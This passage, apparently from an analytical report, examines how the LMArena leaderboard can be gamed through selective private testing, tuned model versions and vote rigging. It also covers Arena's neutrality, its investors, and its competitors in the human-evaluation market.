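The researchers also tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

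Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within normal statistical noise. This is correct, because each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, and two identical models with that margin would differ by about 12 points on average. But a lab that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise, so Arena's explanation does not answer the criticism.

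### How large the advantage is

The two sides gave very different estimates of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. The summary of its simulation reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own simulation put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

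Arena's estimate is plausible. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of a little over 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. Ties reduce the random error, which could explain the remaining difference from Arena's estimate. But assuming 3,000 votes favours Arena, because its policy allows a test to end after 1,000, when the same calculation gives about 25 points.

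In practice, a lab's versions differ in quality, so part of what it gains by choosing the best is real. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error is still 10. The best score will then be about 34 points above the average version's true strength. About 27 of those points come from voters' real preference for that version, and 7 come from luck. Arena defends this kind of selection, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

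The researchers object partly on grounds of fairness, because a lab that tests ten versions can pick the one Arena's voters like best, while a lab that tests only one has to guess what they like. In their simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival this way. Arena replied that every lab may submit as many versions as it likes if there is capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It later added that some developers engage with the site more than others.

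Arena also denied that it had an "unstated policy". Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS announced that the leaderboard would list only publicly released models. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that labs could test multiple versions, which implies that the rules had not made this clear. A small developer could have read the rules without realizing that it could enter ten versions.

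### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

Luck in a private test has no effect on later votes. If Arena combines votes from before and after the release, the bias shrinks in proportion to the share of old votes:

remaining bias = initial bias × old votes ÷ (old votes + new votes)

A bias of 15 points after 1,200 votes falls to about 6 points after 2,000 new votes and below 2 points after 10,000. Arena is therefore right that the bias disappears as votes accumulate. It could remove the bias at once by discarding the old votes, but its policy does not commit it to that.

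The lab may have finished advertising by then. A model's score gets the most attention at launch, when most of the votes behind it may still come from the private test. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary, but a lab can leave that word out when it quotes the score in a press release.

Fresh votes also don't remove the other part of the advantage. If a lab has chosen the version that best suits Arena's voters, new votes from the same kind of people will favor it too. The score then accurately measures what those voters like, but it may overstate how well the model serves anyone else.

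### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers thought the score was for the released model.

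Three days later, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site, where it entered the ranking in 32nd place.

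The published battles showed that voters had rewarded the experimental model's long, chatty answers full of emojis. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data to labs, says the model answered a question about the time with bullet points and bold text but did not give the time. Surge also says its staff disagreed with 52 percent of the 500 Arena votes they examined. Surge competes with Arena for labs' money, and programmers in the BigCodeArena study agreed with users far more often than Surge's staff did, more than 80 percent of the time.

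Meta fell from second place to 32nd because it had tuned one model to voters' tastes and released another. Lucky scores cannot explain a drop that large. Payment played no known part, because Arena did not launch AI Evaluations until five months later. Arena now requires a lab to release the same version that earned the score, which directly addresses this case.

### Training on data from Arena

A lab whose models appear often in battles collects many user prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8 percent, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs.

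Arena disputed a related figure, that open-source models accounted for only about 9 percent of the data. By its own count, open models took part in 40.9 percent. The two sides used different definitions, and the researchers' 8.9 percent covered only fully open-source models. They gave another 29.7 percent for open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but keep other parts, such as the training data, private, for a total of 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

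Arena chose to show some models more often than others. The researchers found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 percent of battles, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest labs often had several of them. That is reasonable for a free chatbot site, but it also gives the most data to labs that already lead.

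Private tests add to the imbalance. When Cohere went from one model version on the site to three, its share of the prompts collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. A lab that buys tests of several versions therefore gets more data from users as well as more chances at a high score.

Old prompts can help a lab prepare for new ones. The researchers examined 197,217 single-turn conversations Cohere had received and found that 7.3 percent of December 2024's prompts appeared again, word for word, in January. Counting near-duplicates raised the share to 9 percent. Arena now limits the number of votes it counts on identical prompts, which makes memorized answers less useful, but a lab can still prepare for the topics users ask about most.

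To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They had each version answer 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test compiled from Arena users' questions. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

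| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena data improved performance on Arena but not on other tasks.

Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live site. The researchers had chosen the test because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6 percent. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate a model trained on very similar questions.

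The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. Practice at answering people's requests could make a model much more useful without raising its score on an exam in law or physics. A better check would be whether people outside Arena also preferred the model trained on Arena's data. The experiment makes it likely that the data helps a lab do well on Arena, but does not show how much.

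### Arena's experiment with 5 million votes

Arena tried something similar with image models in October 2026 and tested the results on its live leaderboard. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an image. They then had an image model produce 24 images for each prompt and adjusted that model to make high-scoring images more likely. Arena's three founders co-wrote the paper.

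The method raised FLUX.2-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, from 1,133 to 1,202 points, far more than chance would explain. It raised Ideogram 4 from 1,204 to 1,224, above every open-source model on the leaderboard. That gain is just large enough to be convincing, given a margin of error of 13 points on the new score.

Arena says in its summary of the study that the method pushed FLUX.2-dev to "#2" on the live leaderboard. That rank is probably among open models only, because Google's Nano Banana 2, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and several others score higher in the paper.

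When the image model was trained on votes alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality of the images levelled off and then fell. The image model added generic decoration and did not follow parts of the request. Ban and colleagues therefore added checklists, which they call rubrics. An AI judge checked, for example, whether every requested object was present, and for some prompts it also checked for things the user had not wanted. When later training produced garbled text, or photorealistic images for prompts that asked for a drawing, they withheld the reward for those images.

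They also repeated the training with PickScore, a reward model that anyone can download, instead of the one built from Arena's votes. Two AI judges then compared the new images with those from the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore only | 46.1% | 51.7% |
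| Full method with Arena votes | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Full method with PickScore | 62.6% | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the rest of the method, especially the checklists. Arena's votes did a little better than PickScore according to one judge and worse according to the other. In a simpler version of the method, a reward model trained on 500,000 votes gave a win rate of 61.1 percent, and training on more than ten times as many votes raised it only to 64.2 percent. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so that gain is uncertain. A lab that wants to improve an image model may therefore gain little from access to Arena's full vote collection. The experiment did not cover text models.

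Some of the improvement was probably real. Users chose the new images in blind battles, two AI judges from different companies agreed with them, and the checklists rewarded following instructions. Training on votes alone failed, which also suggests that a lab can't easily raise an image model's rank just by imitating past winners. But the training prompts, the prompts for the AI judges and the final votes all came from Arena's users. Ban and colleagues did not test the models with anyone outside Arena, so the study can't show whether an advertising agency or a textbook publisher would also prefer the new images.

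Models can gain points without training on Arena users' votes. In its November study of AI judges that operate finished applications, Arena also trained a model using only such a judge, and the model gained 50 points. This gain is easier to accept as real progress because working applications are useful to people outside Arena.

### False votes and betting markets

A lab, or anyone else, could also try to change a model's score with dishonest votes. In 2025, two research teams estimated how many votes this would take by running simulations based on past votes, not by testing the live site. Min, Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, whose authors include Arena's founders, gave an estimate of roughly a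 thousand. Those are tiny shares of Arena's total votes, but a few hundred can matter when two models have almost equal scores.

Arena worked with the second team on stronger defences. The site screens out automated visitors, limits how fast people can vote and looks for suspicious voting patterns. The team concluded that these measures would make manipulation much more expensive, though they do not make it impossible. Arena does not publish how many false votes it catches.

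Betting gives people a reason to manipulate Arena's ranking that has nothing to do with selling AI. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have let people bet on which company has the best model, and have used Arena's leaderboard to settle the bets. A gambler who tampers with the votes needs the ranking to be wrong only on the day the bet settles. A lab has less to gain from tampering because it needs a high rank for months, and it has more to lose because exposure would cause a scandal.

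### Arena's case for its neutrality

Arena's founders defended their independence on a TechCrunch podcast. TechCrunch introduced the discussion by asking how they could build a neutral benchmark "when the companies they're ranking are also their backers". In the programme's description, it also asks whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest, and notes that the founders call their answer "structural neutrality".

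Under Arena's published rules, users choose the winners in anonymous battles, a public program turns their votes into scores, and public tests go ahead whether or not the developer pays. To favour a customer, an employee would have to break these rules rather than just judge its model generously.

When LMArena announced its first funding round in May 2025, it promised "a neutral, trustworthy platform without exclusivity" and said that it should never sacrifice users' trust for commercial success. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes independence from the labs as central to what Arena sells. In October 2026, Arena told investors and the public that the world needed a neutral third party to test whether AI was safe in real use, according to IT之家.

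These rules govern how Arena counts votes, but Arena's staff still make choices that affect the results. They decide how often each model appears, which votes to discard, when to retire a model and which adjustments to apply by default. Each choice may have a good technical reason and still favour one kind of developer over another. If labs supply most of Arena's revenue, its staff will hear the labs' objections to a proposed change more often than a university's.

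Arena has nonetheless published results unfavorable to its customers. Its adjustment for factual accuracy lowered the scores of some Google models, and it reported false claims by leading agents in its Alignment Index. Both were optional or separate from the main ranking, so they did less commercial damage than changing the default score would have.

### Investors with stakes in ranked labs

The companies Arena ranks fund it mainly as customers. None of the labs The Information named as customers appears in Arena's published lists of investors, which are mostly venture capital firms. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* lists Felicis, UC Investments, a16z, Lightspeed and four others as investors in the January round.

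Several of these firms have also invested in the labs. Khosla Ventures, which led the October round with Lightspeed, was one of OpenAI's first outside investors, in 2019. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025, two months before Arena announced its seed round, which Lightspeed joined. Lightspeed has also backed xAI and Mistral, as has a16z, which helped lead Arena's seed round. Salesforce Ventures, which joined the October round, has also invested in Anthropic.

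An investor in both a lab and Arena may have much more at stake in the lab. The March 2025 round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so a 1 percent stake was worth $615 million. A 1 percent stake in Arena was worth $31 million in October 2026. An investor with both stakes would gain about as much from a 5 percent rise in Anthropic's value as from a doubling of Arena's.

That gives investors a motive to change a score, but not the means. Their interests also conflict. Extra points for Anthropic would hurt OpenAI, in which Khosla has invested, and Lightspeed owns shares in several competing labs. A scandal would reduce the value of every investor's stake in Arena. Investor influence is a greater risk in decisions that affect many labs at once, such as how much user data Arena shares with model developers. When Lightspeed joined the seed round, its partner Bucky Moore described Arena as building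 "one of the most valuable data assets in AI", which labs use to improve their products. A firm with stakes in both Arena and the labs may profit from both if Arena shares data generously.

Arena's evaluation policy contains no rule about investors' other holdings. The company could reduce concern about those holdings by disclosing whether investors have any say in leaderboard rules and whether they can see private test results. A lab would not want a rival's shareholder to learn how its unreleased model performed.

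### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have had a similar conflict since the early 1970s. Investors originally paid for the grades, but the agencies then began to charge the companies that issue the bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging issuers, while S&P charged investors until 1974. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

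Arena differs from S&P in two ways that make this kind of inflation harder. S&P's own analysts chose the grades, while Arena's users choose the winners. And a rating agency can give every customer a better grade, since any number of bonds can be rated AAA, but Arena can't move every lab up the ranking.

Ratings shopping, in which issuers obtain several ratings and publish only the best, is a closer parallel to Arena. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, used a mathematical model to show that it makes published ratings too favourable even when every agency is honest. In the model, the bias is largest for complicated assets, where honest ratings differ most. A lab that tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits in the same way, so the leaderboard can favour the labs that run the most tests even if Arena counts every vote correctly.

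### Which criticisms from 2025 still apply

Singh and colleagues ended their study with five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of April 2026, the version it last updated.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena publishes scores only for public models |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time per lab | No fixed limit |
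| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Show models most often where scores are uncertain | Roughly equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list of retired models |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these, the public list of retired models. In 2025 the researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The list discloses retirements but doesn't stop them from affecting scores. In the researchers' simulation of four models, the final ranking changed when one model left halfway through and users then began to ask different kinds of questions. Retirements affected 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones, a smaller gap than the dispute might suggest.

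Arena has partly addressed the criticism of how it selects models for battles. The weighting it introduced in July 2025 should keep frequent appearances from raising a model's score, but a developer whose model appears more often still receives more prompts.

Arena's rules on private tests now cover more models but are less specific. In 2025, Arena promised to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current policy applies the label, now "preliminary", to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, which covers far more cases, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000. The 20 percent limit on shared votes in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* is also gone, so the concern about labs training on Arena's data may be more serious now than in 2025.

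Labs can still test many versions of a model and publish only one score, which is the main criticism of the ranking. Arena could address much of this criticism without revealing any lab's secrets by listing the number of versions the lab tested beside each new score. Readers who saw that a model was the best of 27 versions would know to wait for more votes before trusting the score.

None of the 2025 evidence can show whether payment affects ranks, because Singh and colleagues' data ended in April of that year and Arena began charging for evaluations in September. A study of the period since then would have to compare labs that pay with labs that do not, and count the private tests each had run. Arena does not publish its customer list or the number of tests its customers have run.

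## Who competes for the same money

The Next Web reported in June that Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. These companies pay people to help labs with post-training, and each earns far more than Arena. Arena also has a much closer rival, a voting site called Design Arena, which The Next Web did not mention.

### What labs buy from paid graders

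Mercor finds specialists for labs and pays them for their work. Sacra's company profile *Mercor* describes a 20-minute video interview in which an AI system asks applicants about their experience and gives them a case study. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that many of the contractors know subjects such as software engineering, law or medicine. They rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach. A lab can train a model directly on a tax lawyer's corrected answer, while a vote on Arena records only a preference.

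Surge AI and Scale AI sell similar work, as does Handshake, a careers network that recruits students and graduates as graders. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of Surge's growth to about a dozen labs, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all of which were also Arena customers in January.

Arena and these companies therefore share customers, but their products are only partly interchangeable. A lab that needs 10,000 worked tax returns can't get them from Arena, and a panel of accountants is a poor guide to how much the public will like a chatbot. But the overlap is growing. Arena shares conversation data that labs can use in training, and Mercor now sells evaluations to businesses as well as labs.

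Foody (2026), Mercor's co-chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company builds tests from each customer's workflows, with help from experts in the field. An insurer could have Mercor check whether a model follows the insurer's rules for handling claims. Arena's users are unlikely to ask about those rules, so Mercor has the stronger offer for a business with specialized work.

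### How volunteers compare with paid graders

According to Sacra, Mercor charges $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. If a specialist needs six minutes to compare two answers, each comparison costs a lab $6 to $20, and 5,000 comparisons cost $30,000 to $100,000.

Arena pays its voters nothing, but its customers may not pay much less than they would to a competitor that pays its raters. The site collected about 29 million votes between January and June, or roughly 5 million a month. June's revenue was about $8.3 million, or about $1.70 per vote at that rate. If only a quarter of the votes came from paid tests, customers paid about $7 for each of those votes, partly to cover the cost of the other battles.

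Paid specialists are better than voters at finding mistakes. A doctor can spot a wrong dose that most voters would miss, but may be a poor judge of whether a patient would understand the explanation.

A lab that pays graders can also choose the prompts and ask for written reasons. Arena's volunteer users ask what they like, so rare subjects take a long time to cover. But these users also bring requests that the lab's staff would not have thought to test.

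Either method can be faster. If 500 trained graders each made ten comparisons an hour, they would finish 5,000 in an hour. Sacra reports that a single Mercor project can involve more than 5,000 contractors. Before they start, though, the lab has to write instructions and Mercor has to find suitable people. Arena's voters are already on the site, but a test there takes days.

Paying people also attracts fraud. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and of suspected North Korean workers among Mercor's contractors. Mercor says it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. Arena has to guard against false votes, but its voters don't join to earn wages.

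### How Arena compares in size

Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion early in 2026, according to The Next Web. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) cites a post in which Foody said it had passed $2 billion in June. Sacra estimates it reached $3 billion at the end of October.

The figures for Surge are older. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that Surge earned more than $1 billion a year and had not raised outside money. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for the whole of 2025.

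| Company | Revenue | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Above $2 billion, annualized | June 2026 | Company statement, cited by Riley |
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualized | October 2026 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion, annualized | Not stated | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion for the year | 2025 | Moreau |
| Handshake (AI training) | Nearly $1 billion, annualized | April 2026 | The Information, cited by The Next Web |
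| Arena | Above $100 million, annualized | June 2026 | Company statement by Angelopoulos |

In June, Mercor's annualized revenue was about 20 times Arena's. With that figure for Mercor, the four larger companies' combined revenue was about $5.9 billion, and Arena's was less than 2 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and Surge's is not a run rate.

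Comparing Arena's revenue with Mercor's also understates Arena's size, because most of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, and its gross margin in the second quarter was 33 percent. At that margin, Mercor's $2 billion in annualized revenue leaves about $660 million after direct costs. Arena's $100 million is about 15 percent of that, although Arena still has to pay for the computing behind its models' answers.

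The same difference helps explain why investors paid more for each dollar of Arena's revenue. Mercor's November funding round valued it at $20 billion, or about 7 times Sacra's October estimate of its annualized revenue, compared with up to 31 times for Arena. Sacra says contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of Mercor's revenue. Mercor's valuation was 17 to 22 times the annualized revenue left after paying them.

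Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April, The Next Web reported. That is about 22 percent a month, the same average rate as Arena's between December and June. Labs were spending much more on human judgment of every kind, so Arena's growth doesn't by itself show that they were switching from paid graders to public votes.

Labs can also withdraw this money quickly. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and, according to 茄子, had not resumed by late July. Mercor wants to depend less on labs and expects them to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If it succeeds, it will compete with Arena for business customers as well as labs.

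### Why Yupp closed

The Next Web wrote in June that Arena had "no direct competitor left standing" because Yupp had shut down. Yupp launched in June 2025 with more than 500 models and showed users two or more answers to each prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reports that a16z crypto, an Andreessen Horowitz fund, led Yupp's $33 million seed round. Andreessen Horowitz had helped lead Arena's seed round a month earlier.

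Yupp's plan closely resembled Arena's, except that Yupp also rewarded users for their feedback. According to YesPress, an unsigned company profile, users earned credits they could spend on more AI use or exchange for cash.

Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs before it announced its closure on 31 March 2026. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp said it had not found a strong enough product-market fit.

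Yupp's co-founder and chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, blamed changes in the market, especially the rise of agents. "The future is not just models but agentic systems," he said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance. Comparing single answers reveals little about how well an agent uses tools over a long task. Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, adds that labs were relying more on specialists with doctorates, and that users tire of comparing models because most want one system that works.

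Arena faced the same changes and still grew. It reached $100 million in annualized revenue at about the time it opened Agent Mode, so very little of that money can have come from testing agents there. Labs were still willing to pay for public votes on models, even if they did not want Yupp's.

### Design Arena and other rivals

Design Arena sells labs a service very similar to Arena's. A user describes something to make, such as a website, logo, game or video, and four anonymous models each produce a version. The user then ranks the versions by comparing them in pairs. Like Arena, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a public leaderboard.

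Sacra estimates that Design Arena reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, more than half of what Arena had announced a month earlier. Labs pay Design Arena for private evaluations, preference data, launch-day tests and analysis of a model's weaknesses. The company had about 5.3 million users in August but only about ten employees, which would put its revenue at an extraordinary $6 million per employee. Even if that estimate is too high, the claim that Arena had no direct competitor was wrong, because Design Arena had signed its first major lab in the months after September 2025.

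The two sites differ mainly in what they cover. Arena has far more data on ordinary chat, while Design Arena has separate rankings for categories such as logos, slides and 3D objects. It also ranks finished products, such as the app builder Replit, alongside the models that power them. Design Arena's scores can be less precise because a model needs only about 200 comparisons for its score to count as reliable, according to Sacra. On Arena's scale, the margin of error after 200 votes would be at least 48 points, compared with 22 after the 1,000 votes that Arena requires.

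Other companies compete with parts of Arena's service. Contra Labs has professional designers compare models' work, rate it and explain their ratings in writing. Knowing why a designer rejected a page makes it easier for a lab to correct the fault than knowing only the result of a vote. Artificial Analysis runs its own voting site for images. It also combines measures of quality with price and speed, which helps buyers decide whether a slightly better model is worth the extra cost. Scale AI and Surge offer graders under contract and formal records of the grading, which suits customers who must justify their choice of model to an auditor.

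### What labs can use instead

The largest labs have many more users than Arena, and can give two versions of a model to different groups to see which group returns more often or accepts more answers. Sacra warns that these tests could replace some of what Design Arena sells, and the same applies to Arena. It adds that design companies such as Adobe and Canva can see which images their customers publish, edit or discard, which may be a better guide to commercial value than a vote.

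However, a lab's own users normally see only that lab's models, so their behaviour can show that version B is better than version A, but not how B compares with a rival's latest release. They also know whose product they are using. A private test on Arena avoids both problems.

AI judges are cheaper than people and can assess answers to confidential prompts that a lab would never put on a public site. But they favour their own answers, so a lab still needs human judgments to check them, though it may already have enough from earlier tests.

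For some tasks, a lab can replace voters and AI judges with a simulated workplace, in which a program checks whether the model booked the right flight or corrected the right entry in a ledger. According to 茄子, some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain cases. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that makes them, in July 2026. Arena's votes are harder to replace where no program can check the result, as with the tone of a letter or the appeal of a picture.

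Public bodies can evaluate models without relying on the labs' money. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and for cheating, which requires expertise that most of Arena's voters lack. Its work is an alternative to the Alignment Index, but a lab could not use it to learn which of three chatbots people will prefer. Compar:IA, the French voting site, is closer to Arena's main service. It shows that a government can support such a site without a company selling evaluations to the labs on the leaderboard.

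### What an established ranking is worth

Yupp closed in the middle of the six months in which Arena's annualized revenue more than tripled. Both companies offered labs data on ordinary users' preferences, so a general fall in demand for such data cannot explain why Yupp failed.

Arena's leaderboard probably explains much of the difference between Arena and Yupp. A private test on Arena helps a lab predict a public result that its customers and rivals will see. Yupp's leaderboard was less than a year old. A test on Yupp might have revealed as much about a model's quality, but it was a weaker guide to the Arena ranking that labs advertised. A lab that already bought tests from Arena had little reason to pay Yupp for a second opinion from a similar group of people.

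Arena had other advantages. By January 2026 it had raised $250 million and had more than 5 million users a month, while Yupp raised $33 million and attracted 1.3 million users in its lifetime. Yupp also spent money rewarding its users. Any of these differences could have decided the outcome, and comparing two companies can't separate their effects.

Design Arena's growth is evidence that a newcomer does not need an established ranking. It started in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users, and has disclosed only $7.9 million in funding. It succeeded with labs by focusing on design, which Arena covered less completely. Arena's established ranking therefore seems to protect it best against sites that ask similar people similar questions.

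That protection also depends on labs continuing to see Arena as neutral. After Meta invested in Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI said they would look for other suppliers. A lab that lost confidence in Arena could also take its spending elsewhere, but its models would stay on the public leaderboard. As long as buyers read that leaderboard, the lab would still have a reason to want its models' scores before launch.
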